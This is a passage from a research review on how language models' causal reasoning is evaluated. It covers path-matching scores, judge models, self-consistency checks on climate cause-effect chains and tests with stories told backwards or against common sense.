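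## The view that steps must be scored separately from the answer

Most of the evidence for the first two views comes from final answers, and a final answer can be right for the wrong reason. Suppose a model correctly says that climate change causes flooding, but explains that this happens because melting sea ice raises sea levels. The explanation is wrong because sea ice already floats, so its melting barely changes the sea level. On the third view, a correct answer or a fluent chain of steps is evidence of mechanistic reasoning only after someone has checked the steps against something independent of the model, such as an expert's causal graph or the records of a fault that the testers introduced.

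Researchers who work on practical diagnosis often argue for scoring the steps separately from the answer. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a paper on faults in cloud computing, objects that many tests only measure how closely a model's description of the root cause resembles the correct one. Such a score can hide a partly wrong diagnosis, and it ignores how the fault spread. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds that engineers act on a diagnosis, so they need to know whether the evidence supports it. The name of the faulty server may be enough for an engineer who only has to choose which one to restart, but it doesn't explain how the fault reached the other servers.

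Coherence alone is weak evidence that a chain is correct. Kim, Gao and colleagues (2026) mixed 160 deliberately corrupted chains with chains written by models in *PertReason*, a benchmark on how drugs and genetic changes affect genes in a cell. Evaluators applied fixed rules without knowing where each chain came from. The corrupted chains had a perfect average score for coherence, while no model averaged above 0.63. For support from biological evidence, the corrupted chains averaged 0.047 out of 1.

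Scoring the answer and the steps separately gives four possible results, and a test that scores only the answer misjudges two of them. It counts a correct answer as a success even when the steps are wrong, missing or not backed by evidence the model inspected. It also counts a wrong answer reached through sound steps as a complete failure.

Step scores alone can't settle the argument about causal parrots, because a model can recite a path as easily as an answer, as gpt-5-nano did with the Asia graph.

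### Matching a path to a reference

Let V be the set of events in the model's answer and E the set of links, and let Vᵣ and Eᵣ be the events and links in the reference path. Lu and colleagues use these two formulas:

Node F1 = 2|V ∩ Vᵣ| / (|V| + |Vᵣ|)

Edge F1 = 2|E ∩ Eᵣ| / (|E| + |Eᵣ|)

The symbol ∩ means the items that the two sets share, and the bars give the number of items in a set. Links have a direction, so B→C does not match C→B. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

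Kim and colleagues use two further scores:

Edge recall = |E ∩ Eᵣ| / |Eᵣ|

Path connectivity = 1 if the links in E form a directed route from the cause to the effect, and 0 otherwise

They count a model's steps as correct if the route is connected and edge recall is at least 0.5.

In this example, the reference path is A→B→C→D, where A is drought, B is hardened soil, C is runoff and D is flooding. The table gives the scores for five possible answers.

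| Answer | Node F1 | Edge F1 | Edge recall | Connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→B→C→D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| A→C→B→D | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | yes |
| A→B→D | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.33 | yes |
| A→B and C→D | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 | no |
| Every event causes every later one | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | yes |

The answer A→C→B→D, in which drought causes runoff and runoff hardens the soil, contains all four events, so its node F1 is 2×4/(4+4) = 1. None of its three links is in the reference, so its edge F1 is 0. A test that checked only whether the model named the right events would give this answer full marks.

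The answer A→B→D includes three of the four events, which gives a node F1 of 2×3/(3+4) = 0.86. One of its two links matches the reference, which gives an edge F1 of 2×1/(2+3) = 0.4. Drought does harden soil, and hardened soil can lead to flooding, so the answer may contain no error even though it is coarser than the reference. It still fails Kim and colleagues' test because its edge recall is only 0.33.

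The fourth answer omits the link between hardened soil and runoff. It still has the highest edge F1 of the four imperfect answers, and only path connectivity detects the omission. The last answer has perfect edge recall because it includes every link in the reference, plus three that are not. Kim and colleagues chose recall as their main score because a model may add links that are true but missing from the reference. Recall does not penalise a model for listing too many links, so they also report precision, the share of the model's links that match the reference.

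Node F1 also gives credit for repeating the cause and effect when the question supplies them. The answer A→D names no mediator but still scores 2×2/(2+4) = 0.67. Excluding the cause and effect from the count would reduce its score to 0.

Another common measure is structural Hamming distance, which *EvoCause* (2026) defines as the number of links to add, delete or reverse to turn the answer into the reference, so lower is better. If the reference is A→B→C→D, the answer A→B→D has a distance of 3, because B→D must be deleted and B→C and C→D added. A blank answer also has a distance of 3, so the measure can favour models that write little. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), Saklad, Chadha and colleagues had ten models reconstruct causal diagrams from the text of 292 academic papers. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest F1, 0.295, but the best distance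 when adjusted for graph size.

These scores do not have standard names. In *EvoCause*, "Node F1" compares a method's predicted root causes with the true ones, so it measures the accuracy of the final answer but not of the steps.

Kim and colleagues tested what different scores detect by altering 160 of their reference chains. Each link has a sign that shows whether one gene activates or inhibits the next. Flipping the sign of an important link lowered edge recall and edge F1 by 0.21 on average but did not change a version of connectivity that accounts for order. Shuffling the links lowered that version of connectivity by 0.37 and left recall and F1 unchanged. Adding an irrelevant link from a database of known biological relations lowered F1 by 0.10 and had no effect on recall. Reporting only one of these scores would therefore miss some kinds of error.

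### When a true account scores badly

The formulas treat the reference as the only correct mechanism, but many effects have several. A model that explains flooding through heavy rain will match few links in a reference path that runs through drought. Lu and colleagues address this by merging the known routes of a fault into one reference graph. This helps precision, but if the graph contains two separate routes of equal length, a model that gives one of them in full has an edge recall of only 0.5.

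Reference paths can also be doubtful. An expert who audited a sample of Kim and colleagues' paths judged that 58% were supported and most of the others were uncertain. In Allein and colleagues' 2025 study, people disagreed about climate chains. A low score can therefore mean that the model is wrong, that it took another valid route, or that the reference is wrong.

Differences in detail cause similar trouble. A grader could accept B→D whenever the reference contains a route from B to D, so the coarser answer in the example would pass. But A→D would then pass too, although it gives no intermediate steps. Saklad and colleagues avoid part of the problem by telling the model how many events to include. This makes answers easier to compare, but it gives the model a hint that a user asking "how?" would not.

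Skipping a mediator is sometimes a real error. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on whether one variable directly causes another, using pairs from six published graphs. For example, if exposure to a virus causes infection and infection causes a positive test, exposure causes the positive test only indirectly. The models wrongly labeled 40.0% of indirect pairs as direct, compared with 28.2% of pairs that were neither indirect nor reversed. About four fifths of the errors on indirect pairs came with a stated confidence of 80% or higher.

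These errors depend partly on which variables a graph includes. If a graph leaves out infection, for example, an arrow from exposure to a positive test is correct. The models may not always have had information about which mediators the reference graph contained. But they were explicitly instructed to look for direct causes, and they also accepted 36.0% of pairs in which cause and effect were reversed, an error that the choice of variables can't explain.

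Feedback loops raise a different problem, because both directions can be right. Dry soil kills plants, and soil without plants dries out faster. If the reference is a chain from dry soil to dead plants, a grader will mark the opposite arrow as a reversal. A graph can include both arrows, and the formulas for node F1 and edge F1 stay the same. Saklad and colleagues found at least one loop in 90.4% of their diagrams, and models did about equally well on diagrams with and without loops.

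Signs also matter in loops. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (2025) tests models on loops made of invented words. In one loop, more funkados lead to more maxabizers, which lead to more marticatenes, then more refluppers, and finally more funkados, so an increase anywhere in the loop feeds itself. An answer that made one of the four signs negative would describe a loop in which an increase eventually holds itself back. It would still have the right words and arrows, so it would score 1.0 on node F1 and on an edge F1 that ignores signs, despite getting the behaviour of the whole system backwards. Llama 3.3's recorded errors on this test include wrong signs.

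### When every link holds but the chain fails

A chain can also fail even when each of its links is true. *ReCo* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2022) studied two ways this happens. In a threshold effect, the first cause is too weak to set off the later steps. Swimming in the sea makes people swallow salt water, and swallowing salt water causes dehydration, but a swimmer swallows tens of millilitres and dehydration takes hundreds. In scene drift, the links belong to different settings. A video game can lead to a dispute, and a dispute can lead to a red card, but only if the dispute happens in a football match.

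Xiong and colleagues built five-event chains by joining cause-effect pairs from two existing collections, one in Chinese and one in English. Annotators then marked the first place where each chain broke. Judging by the sizes of the resulting datasets, 43% of the 1,400 English chains and 52% of the 2,911 Chinese ones had broken by the fourth event. Some of these breaks may come from bad pairs, since the collections were built automatically from text. Their system for spotting unreliable chains was right 71.8% of the time in English, compared with 69.2% for BERT. Both systems are far behind current models, but anyone who grades chains still has to deal with bad pairs and with sound pairs that don't form a valid chain.

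A grader who looks up each link separately in a database of known causes would accept the swimmer's dehydration. A reference path written for the particular case is a better check, because its author had to consider the whole chain. The flooding example poses the same problem. A short dry spell hardens soil a little, and very hard soil makes storm water run off, but that little hardening may not be enough to cause a flood. To judge that chain, a grader needs to know how long the dry spell lasted and how much rain fell.

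### Judges instead of matching

Exact matching requires the model and the reference to use the same names for events. When models write freely, a person or a program has to decide whether "soil baked hard" is the same event as "reduced infiltration". Saklad and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek v3.2, to make these judgements. It compared each event and link with both the reference diagram and the text of the paper, and labelled each one as broader than the reference, narrower than it, or at the same level. It also gave more weight to central parts of the diagram than to peripheral ones.

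The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an overall F1 of 0.535. Between 85% and 90% of the links the models proposed had some support in the text, but only 17% to 33% matched the reference. The models may have missed the mechanism that mattered most to the papers' authors, or the authors may have drawn one of several reasonable diagrams. About an eighth of the events in the reference diagrams did not appear in the text, so a perfect score was hardly possible.

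Saklad and colleagues then gave the models the exact names of all the events, so a program could match the links without a judge. Claude's F1 was 0.551. The two scores are not strictly comparable, but the models still had trouble choosing the same links as the authors, so differences in wording and detail don't seem to be the main reason for the low results.

Scores from four candidate judges had correlations of 0.78 to 0.91, so they don't depend much on the choice of judge. The judges could still all be wrong, because models trained on similar text may rate the same false link as plausible. On the third view, a judge should therefore have a reference or other evidence, as DeepSeek did here.

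Human judges also have limits. Two reviewers checked 500 reference graphs for Lu and colleagues and agreed on 97.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was only 0.59 because both reviewers accepted nearly everything. They were also reviewing finished drafts, and approving a plausible graph is easier than noticing what it lacks. The annotators who looked for breaks in Xiong and colleagues' chains had higher kappas, 0.78 for Chinese and 0.76 for English, perhaps because their question was more specific.

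### Answering questions from the chain alone

Ghermi, Kalogeiton and Laptev (2026), in *From Cause to Effect*, judge a chain of events by how useful it is to a reader. A model watches a video, is told the first and last events, and writes the chain of events that connects them. In one film, it has to explain how a selfie leads to a groundhog being hit by a hiking stick. A second, small language model then reads only the chain and answers multiple-choice questions about what happened. The chain's score is the share of questions the second model answers correctly.

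A language model wrote six to ten questions for each reference chain, each with five options. One option was always that the chain does not settle the matter. The wrong options might name the wrong person or object, or put events in the wrong order. The small reader then tried each question with no information, with only the first and last events, and with the full reference chain. Ghermi and colleagues kept a question only if the reader answered it correctly with the full chain and incorrectly in the other two cases, so the remaining questions depend on the steps in between.

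Two people answered 150 of these questions from the reference chains and got 94.2% right, which shows that the questions are clear. Ghermi and colleagues did not measure how well people do when they watch the videos and write the chains themselves. The table shows the percentage of questions the reader answered correctly from other chains. The last column gives a second score, out of 100, for how closely the events match those in the reference chain in meaning and order.

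| Source of the chain | Questions, film clips | Questions, silent films | Similarity, film clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29.5 | 23.4 | 47.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 26.4 | 22.6 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning first | 24.9 | 21.7 | 40.3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 22.2 | 15.5 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.5 | 16.5 | 54.6 |
| Text model with subtitles, no video | 20.8 | 11.6 | 52.9 |
| Text model with first and last events only | 7.5 | 11.6 | 45.6 |
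| Reference chain for another video | 13.0 | 2.4 | 35.6 |

The filter removed questions that the reader could answer without the steps, so the right baseline is lower than the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. A text model given only the first and last events scored 7.5% on the film clips and 11.6% on the silent films. GPT-5.4-mini clearly did better, but the reader still couldn't answer most of the questions using its chains.

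A model can understand causes well and still write a poor chain because it missed an object in the video. On the film clips, Qwen3.5-9B scored almost the same with subtitles alone as with both subtitles and video, so the silent films are the better test of whether a model can follow events on screen. The commercial models tested were small, cheap versions, and stronger ones might do much better.

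The two scores often disagree. GPT-5.4-mini was the best model on the questions, but its similarity score was barely higher than that of a text model guessing from the first and last events. The similarity score leaves little room between good and bad chains, since even a chain from the wrong video gets 35.6. It partly reflects human preferences. When three people compared two chains against the reference and chose the better one, the similarity score was higher for the chain they chose in 79.2% of 256 pairs. Scores based on shared words matched their choice in 62% to 72%.

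Training also affected the two scores differently. When Ghermi and colleagues rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for its question score, that score rose from 21.5 to 37.8 on the film clips, while similarity rose only from 54.6 to 57.0. When they rewarded similarity instead, similarity reached 60.1 and the question score reached 26.8.

The question method tolerates differences in wording better than exact matching, and a coarse chain can pass if it contains the facts needed to answer the questions. The scores also depend on the reader. Larger readers mostly ranked the models in the same order, but a very small one could not distinguish good chains from bad ones on the silent films. Because every question comes from a single reference chain, a model that describes another true route between the same two events loses marks.

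## Whether models stand by the causal steps they generate

A tester can check a model's causal steps without a reference path by splitting a chain the model has written into its links and asking the same model about each link separately. If a model explains flooding through heavy rain, it should answer yes when asked whether heavy rain causes floods and no when asked whether floods cause heavy rain. People have little reason to trust links that the model later contradicts, but consistent answers don't prove a link true, since a model can repeat a mistake. Allein and colleagues ran this check on tens of thousands of links in their 2025 study of climate arguments.

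### 276 claims, nine models and one prompt

The claims came from people arguing about climate change online, 95 from Reddit and 181 from X. Specialists in argumentation picked out each cause and effect by hand and reworded them as short noun phrases. For example, one person wrote that deforestation had removed so many nutrients from the soil that only eucalyptus would grow there. The specialists drew two pairs from this post, deforestation → nutrient loss in the soils and nutrient loss in the soils → monoculture. Other pairs were vaguer, such as business → climate change.

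Six of the nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, answered directly, while o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek R1 reasoned first. All nine are now well behind the best models. For each pair, a model received one prompt that defined a causal chain and asked for all possible chains from the cause to the effect. The prompt contained no worked examples, because these might have influenced the number and length of the chains. Its wording also presupposed that the cause leads to the effect, so models were not invited to object if that claim was false.

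One claim was that extra carbon dioxide in the air has increased the world's plant biomass. One of the chains that models wrote for it was excess of CO2 → global warming → melting permafrost → increased nutrient availability → increased plant growth → increase in global plant biomass. Another left out the permafrost and went from warming to more rain and better water supply.

The models differed greatly in how much they wrote. For the claims from X, Mistral Nemo averaged about four chains per pair, o1 about nine and Llama 3.1 Nemotron about 20, though Nemotron wrote 173 for one pair. Most models' chains averaged four or five links, but one of Phi-4-mini's had 523, probably because the model got stuck repeating itself. Allein and colleagues give totals of 16,230 chains and 83,688 links, but the figures in their table add up to 17,095 and 87,355. The differences exactly match o1's counts for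 the Reddit claims.

### The same link in four questions

Allein and colleagues then asked the models four yes-or-no questions about each generated link. The table shows the questions for one link in the permafrost chain.

| Question | Expected answer | Result over all links |
|---|---|---|
| Does global warming cause melting permafrost? | Yes | Models affirmed most links |
| Is melting permafrost caused by global warming? | Yes | Disagreement with the active form: 0.09 to 0.24 |
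| Does melting permafrost cause global warming? | No | Models affirmed about half |
| Is global warming caused by melting permafrost? | No | Disagreement with the active form: 0.25 to 0.51 |

The disagreement figures combine two measures. Hamming distance is the share of links on which the active and passive questions got different answers. Jaccard dissimilarity is the same share, counted only among links that got at least one yes.

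Reasoning models were about as likely as other models to affirm the causal links they had generated. Allein and colleagues see this as a sign of self-consistency. But they take the answers to the reversed and reworded questions as evidence that the models' judgments are "mainly driven by associative pattern matching rather than genuine causal reasoning". This conclusion is close to the parrot view, which predicts that models will sometimes reverse cause and effect.

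The results only partly support this conclusion. A model relying purely on association should affirm reversed links as often as forward ones, but these models affirmed most of the forward links and only about half of the reversed ones, so they were sensitive to direction. This sensitivity might still come from word order. If writers usually mention the cause first, a model can learn that order without learning anything about causes.

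### Reversed links that are true

The expected answer in the third row of the table is wrong. Thawing permafrost releases carbon dioxide and methane, which warm the climate further, so the correct answer is yes in both directions. Allein and colleagues recognise the problem and give the example of melting ice, which leaves a darker surface that absorbs more sunlight, so more ice melts. They also found sources supporting a link in both directions between pollution and harm to trees.

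They justify the expected "no" by the principle that causes come before their effects. This principle holds for particular events, so one summer's thaw cannot have caused the warming that produced it. But the questions ask about kinds of events, without dates, and one summer's thaw can add to the next decade's warming.

Nobody has counted how many of the reversed links are true, so the models' real error rate is unknown. Suppose that 30 of every 100 reversed links are true and a model affirms 50, including all 30 true ones. It would then be wrong about 20 of the 70 false links, or 29%, well below the headline figure of 50%. The open-weight models that Kumar and colleagues tested on published causal graphs accepted 36% of reversed pairs. The models and subjects differed, but both results suggest that models often accept false reversals.

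Some links are also too loose to have a clear direction. In the permafrost chain, increased plant growth leads to an increase in plant biomass, but the two phrases describe nearly the same thing. More biomass also means more leaves, which allow more growth. If the question gives only these two phrases, "yes" is a reasonable answer in either direction.

### What rewording the question shows

Part of the jump in disagreement from forward to reversed links comes from arithmetic, so it is weaker evidence that wording drives the answers than it first appears. If a model affirms 90% of links under both wordings, its two sets of answers can differ on at most 20% of links, but if it affirms 50% under both, they can differ on all of them. The maximum possible disagreement is therefore higher for the reversed links.

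The reversed figures are still bad. The worst score, a Hamming distance of 0.51, is about what tossing a coin for each answer would produce. Even at the best score, 0.25, switching from active to passive voice changed a substantial share of the answers, although the meaning stayed the same.

Allein and colleagues attribute the disagreement to position heuristics, in which a model treats whichever event comes first as the cause. If they are right, "Is global warming caused by melting permafrost?" should get more yeses than "Does melting permafrost cause global warming?", because it mentions the two events in their usual order. The two disagreement measures don't show which wording got more yeses, so they can't confirm this explanation. The researchers also ran each test only once, so some of the disagreement may be random variation in how a model answers the same question.

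### Yes/no questions as a test of direction

A tendency to answer "yes" could explain both why models affirmed most of their own links and why they affirmed half of the reversed ones. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) found this tendency in most of the small and medium-sized open models it tested. The test used 80 CLadder questions with premises that contradict common sense, such as "smoking prevents lung cancer". The correct answer was "yes" for 47.5% of the questions, but seven of nine chat models answered "yes" to between 70% and 100% of them. The other two answered "yes" to 42.5% and 19%.

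By contrast, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports that five models leaned towards "no" on English legal texts. Braun first asked each question with two named options, such as whether a clause was valid or void, and then as a yes/no question. GPT-4o chose the second option 70% more often when it was worded as "no". Four of the five models, including GPT-4o, also answered "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, although "no" then meant the opposite. GPT-4o was one of the nine models in the climate study, so a general habit of answering "yes" isn't a safe explanation for its answers there.

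A control using unrelated events could settle the matter. If a model also says "yes" to half of the questions about unrelated events, its answers to reversed links are weak evidence about causal direction. Allein and colleagues included no unrelated pairs. *ACCESS* (2025), a benchmark of everyday events, mixes 1,000 random pairs with 1,494 causal ones. Models must choose whether the first event causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither. GPT-4o-mini did best, but its accuracy was modest. For climate, the test would need a fourth option, that each causes the other.

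A model's score can depend heavily on the form of the answer. Ding and Zhang gave Qwen2.5-7B the same stories with different ways to answer. It scored 26% when asked whether one event caused the other, and 99% when it had to choose between two arrows pointing in opposite directions. Larger Qwen models and a model from Mistral also did far better with the arrows. The choice is easier because it reveals that exactly one direction is right. Still, guessing would get only about half of these questions right, so a model can give a wrong "yes" or "no" even when it has information about the direction.

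Ding and Zhang also trained a simple classifier to read the answer from the models' internal activity. It was right at least 97% of the time for every model, while the models' own yes/no answers were right 35% to 53% of the time. The classifier's accuracy fell to 67% on average when they trained it on one phrasing and tested it on another, so it had partly learned the form of the question. These stories also state the direction of causation, whereas the models in the climate study had to rely on their own knowledge.

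Problems in which two causes share an effect also test whether models reason by association. Suppose a storm or a burst pipe can flood a cellar, and the two are unrelated. People tend to think a burst pipe is more likely when there has been a storm, as if causes of the same thing went together. When they know that the cellar has flooded and that there was a storm, they also lower their estimate of a burst pipe too little, even though the storm may already explain the flood. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) reports that most models avoided the first error and lowered their estimates more than people did in the second case. A minority associated the causes as people do. These results are evidence against association as a general explanation of how models reason about causes, although judging a single causal link is a different task.

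### From links to whole chains

Allein and colleagues count a chain as intact only if the evaluating model affirms every link and denies every link's reversal. One true reversal is enough to fail the whole chain. A model that knows about the permafrost feedback should therefore reject the permafrost chain, while a less informed model may accept it.

Requiring every link to pass makes a chain very likely to fail. If each link independently had a 50% chance of passing, a chain of four links would pass about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and a chain of eight would pass 0.4% of the time. The true figures could be much higher because real links aren't independent. Links in one chain share a subject, and a model may be lenient about all of them. Even so, a model with few intact chains can do fairly well on single links.

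The models judged one another's chains as well as their own. Chains by the reasoning models and GPT-4o passed most often, which Allein and colleagues attribute to a better grasp of clear causal relations. Shorter chains may also have helped, since every extra link is another chance to fail. On the X claims, o1-mini's chains averaged 3.8 links and Phi-4-mini's averaged 11. But length can't fully explain the results, because chains by GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were about as long as those by several weaker models.

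Chain length had no consistent effect on the share of links judged causal. Allein and colleagues had expected the share to fall as chains grew, but the relation was significant for only some models, and its direction varied. The number of chains a model wrote for a pair had no consistent effect either. A long chain may therefore have links as good as a short chain's and still be more likely to contain an error, because it has more links.

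Checking the links one at a time also misses threshold effects. Allein and colleagues give the example of cold → narrowed blood vessels → increased blood pressure → stroke → death, but most people who get cold do not have a stroke.

### The human judges

Ten master's and PhD students from a communication faculty judged 36 of the chains, all written by o1 for claims from X. The chains formed 18 pairs, each with one chain that the models had tended to accept and one of roughly equal length that the models had tended to reject. Four students judged each chain without knowing that a language model had written it. They decided whether every link was causal and whether the chain was coherent, meaning that each step followed naturally from the one before. By majority vote, they judged every link causal in 27 chains and found 24 chains coherent.

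The students and the models disagreed about the links in half the chains, as expected by chance. If the models accept half of the chains and the students independently accept three quarters, the two will agree on half of them. The models' verdicts therefore did not help predict which chains people would accept.

The students also hardly agreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.084 for the links and 0.035 for coherence, barely above chance. If each student had approved chains at random three quarters of the time, about 27 of the 36 would have received at least three of the four votes, so random approval could explain the total. The chains may still be good, because kappa is also low when judges approve of nearly everything. But the test included no deliberately broken chains, so it can't show whether the students would have noticed bad ones.

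Two of the chains illustrate the difficulty. One ran from climate change through ocean acidification, the death of shell-forming organisms, disrupted food webs and collapsing fish populations to species at risk of extinction. All four students accepted it, but models accepted it in only one of eight verdicts. The reversal rule may explain this, since a collapse in fish populations can also disrupt food webs. The other chain ran from rich countries to the greenhouse effect, back to rich countries, and then through overconsumption to climate change. Two of the four students accepted it, although the greenhouse effect does not cause rich countries.

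### Checking links against climate reports

A later study replaced the models' own verdicts with an outside source. Allein and Moens (2026), in *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery*, used the same 276 pairs but combined the links for each pair into a causal graph. They built the graphs in three ways:

- A model wrote the whole graph at once.
- A model wrote all the chains at once, as in the 2025 study, and a program merged them.
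- A model extended chains one event at a time, and a search program chose which partial chain to extend next. The program rewarded chains for reaching the final effect, whether or not the steps were true.

The second method used the same nine models. The other two methods used GPT-4o-mini and two small open models, so the study provides no evidence about newer systems.

To check the links, two annotators extracted 653 cause-effect pairs from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Allein and Moens joined these into a network and followed its arrows to get 1,560 pairs in which one event leads to another, directly or through other events. They counted a model's link as valid if the network had a route only in the same direction, and invalid if it had a route in the opposite direction. They left out links with no route either way.

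The table shows how many links they could check and how many of those were valid.

| Method | Reddit: links | Checked | Valid | X: links | Checked | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph, one model | 981 | 5 | 100% | 1,744 | 20 | 100% |
| All chains at once, one model | 2,900 | 6 | 100% | 5,606 | 23 | 100% |
| All chains at once, nine models merged | 23,861 | 141 | 99% | 76,812 | 545 | 95% |
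| One event at a time, one model, 20 rounds | 3,734 | 21 | 52% | 7,459 | 88 | 83% |

These percentages measure whether links point the right way more than whether they are true, because a link between two unrelated events has no route in the network and is left out instead of counting as an error. In the table, when models wrote all the chains at once, nearly all the links that could be checked pointed the right way, which is a much better result than the reversed questions would suggest. A model may put events in the right order when it writes a chain and still answer "yes" when asked about the opposite order.

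However, the evidence is thin. Fewer than 1% of the links in the merged graphs could be checked, and these probably concern well-known relations, because both events had to resemble phrases in the reports. The matching compared letters instead of meanings, so "increased rainfall" and "decreased rainfall" would count as a match (they are 89% similar, and the threshold is 75%), while "heavy rainfall" and "intense precipitation" would not. Allein and Moens attribute the single-model results to GPT-4o, but the link counts for the second method match those that the 2025 study lists for DeepSeek R1.

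The step-by-step method did worst, especially on the Reddit claims, where only 11 of 21 links were valid after 20 rounds, compared with 12 of 13 after 10 rounds. These samples are too small to show that longer searches are harmful, but the search rewarded only reaching the effect, so it did nothing to discourage false links.

Merging several models' causal chains revealed conflicts over direction. When a single model wrote all the chains, about 2% of its graphs contained a cycle, a path from an event back to itself. When Allein and Moens merged the chains of all nine models, 24% of the Reddit graphs and 30% of the X graphs contained one. They treat cycles as a flaw because standard causal graphs do not allow them. Some cycles may come from models that disagree about which event is the cause, and others from real climate feedbacks that no single model described in full.

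The reports could not show whether models had found the right mediators. Allein and Moens looked for original pairs that the network supported and that had at least one event in between. They found four among the X claims and none among the Reddit claims, too few to analyse.

### A newer model and the structure of climate reports

For *ClimateCause*, Allein and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, which is newer than any of the nine models in the 2025 study, though OpenAI has since released better ones. They used the relations in the dataset to test two other abilities, and did not ask the model to write chains.

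In the first test, GPT-5.1 had to predict whether the effect rises or falls when the cause rises. For example, food production from shellfish falls when ocean acidification rises. The model's F1 averaged 0.87 with only the cause and effect, and 0.86 with the original statement as well. The statement made little difference, perhaps because GPT-5.1 had already learned most of the relations or could infer the answer from the names of the events.

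In the second test, GPT-5.1 had to decide which of 512 events belonged to a causal chain, and whether each came at the start, middle or end. It received the full causal graph in one version, and in the other only the statement and a list of events, so that it had to find the causal relations itself. The table gives its average F1 scores.

| Task | Graph provided | Statement and events only |
|---|---|---|
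| Does the event belong to a chain? | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Where in the chain does it come? | 0.43 | 0.30 |

Only 115 of the events belonged to a chain. Without the graph, GPT-5.1 did only slightly better on the first task than answering "yes" for every event, which would give an F1 of 0.37. With the graph, it needed no knowledge of the climate, and a short program could have scored 1.0 by following the arrows.

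Most of GPT-5.1's errors came from including too many events. A chain needs at least three events, but in 37 of 45 statements that had no chain, GPT-5.1 picked out just one or two events as members in response to at least one version of the prompt. It did the same in 23 of the statements when it was given the graph. Allein and colleagues suggest that the prompt's abstract definition of a chain may have suited text poorly, but this doesn't explain the errors the model made with the graph.

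The wording of the prompt still affected results. When the graph was given as a plain list of arrows, precision on the first task averaged 0.54 over three versions of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.32. GPT-5.1 also contradicted itself between tasks. Its answers about whether an event belongs to a chain should match its answers about the event's position, since an event outside every chain has no position in one, but they differed significantly in 8 of 9 comparisons with the graph and 7 of 9 without it.

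Mistakes in the annotations probably explain some of the errors in the version without a graph. In a first round of 11 statements, the two annotators agreed perfectly on which ones described a cause, but agreed no better than chance on which words signalled it. Each also often missed relations that the other had found. For the remaining statements, one annotated and the other checked. These problems matter much less when GPT-5.1 has the graph, because the correct answers then follow from the graph whether or not its arrows are true.

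GPT-5.1 rarely confused the start of a chain with its end, which suggests that it didn't often read causal relations backwards. This is a weaker test of direction than the reversed questions, because the graph or the statement usually indicates which event is the cause. Neither of the 2026 climate studies tested a newer model with reversed yes/no questions, so they don't show whether newer models still affirm about half of their own links when the links are reversed.

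## Whether models follow a mechanism stated in the prompt

The parrot view predicts that models will fail on unfamiliar mechanisms, even when the prompt gives all the facts they need. If models can use their knowledge of mechanisms, they should also be able to use a mechanism that the prompt states.

### Stories told backwards

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, tested whether models follow a stated mechanism, using about 2,500 short stories. The researchers had a language model generate everyday events, which they joined into chains of 4 to 20. The model then wrote one sentence for each link, making clear that the effect would not have happened without the cause. The researchers gave the finished stories to GPT-4o and other models and asked whether one event had caused another, directly or indirectly.

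Some stories mentioned causes before their effects, and others started with the final effect and worked back. One backward story was about the chain art exhibition → wine tasting → charity fundraiser. It began with the fundraiser, which was possible because a wine tasting had attracted generous patrons. The tasting took place because an art exhibition had drawn a sophisticated audience. The word "because" makes it clear that the exhibition contributed to the fundraiser. A model that treats the first event it reads about as the cause will get this backwards.

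GPT-4o did very well on the forward stories and much worse on the backward ones, especially when they were long. Asking it to reason step by step or showing it worked examples made little difference. The 2025 climate study suggested that models rely on the order of events in a question, but its figures couldn't confirm this. These stories are better evidence because each sentence states the causal direction outright.

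The backward stories were clear enough for people to follow. For the final version of *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave samples of the stories to three graduate students who had not seen the chains. Two students read each story, and in at least 97% of cases both rebuilt the chain exactly.

The final version also tested GPT-5 with its reasoning set to high, and the gap between forward and backward stories closed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama models still had the gap. GPT-5 made a few mistakes on the forward stories, where some other models were almost perfect, and Yamin and colleagues take this as a sign of actual reasoning. The mistakes are weak evidence, because models make mistakes for many reasons, but the closed gap is much stronger evidence. The older models' results favour the parrot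 view, but GPT-5's result means that reliance on word order is not a fixed limit of language models.

### Stories that contradict common sense

Other stories kept the forward order but described unlikely effects. In one, a stressful job causes a woman to lose sleep, the lack of sleep makes her unusually cheerful, and her happiness improves her thinking. A model asked whether the stressful job led to increased happiness should answer yes. GPT-4o generally found the right relation only when that relation matched what is normally true.

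Yamin and colleagues prompted the model to use these invented stories "as context", so the question could reasonably be read as being about stressful jobs in general. They used a clearer prompt for a further set of stories, asking what was true "according to the hypothetical narrative". These stories had chains of three to nine events from CauseNet, a database of causal claims collected from the web. To find surprising relations, the researchers asked the model whether each relation would be atypical. It answered yes for about 5%, such as erosion of a stream's banks leading to higher prices.

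Each story has two versions, one written by GPT-4o and one that combines sentences from the original web pages. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in per cent. For the last column, GPT-4o wrote out the story's causal graph and the researchers read the answer from it.

| Story | Direct answer | Step by step | Answer read from graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o, expected relation | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
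| Written by GPT-4o, surprising relation | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Web sentences, expected relation | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Web sentences, surprising relation | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

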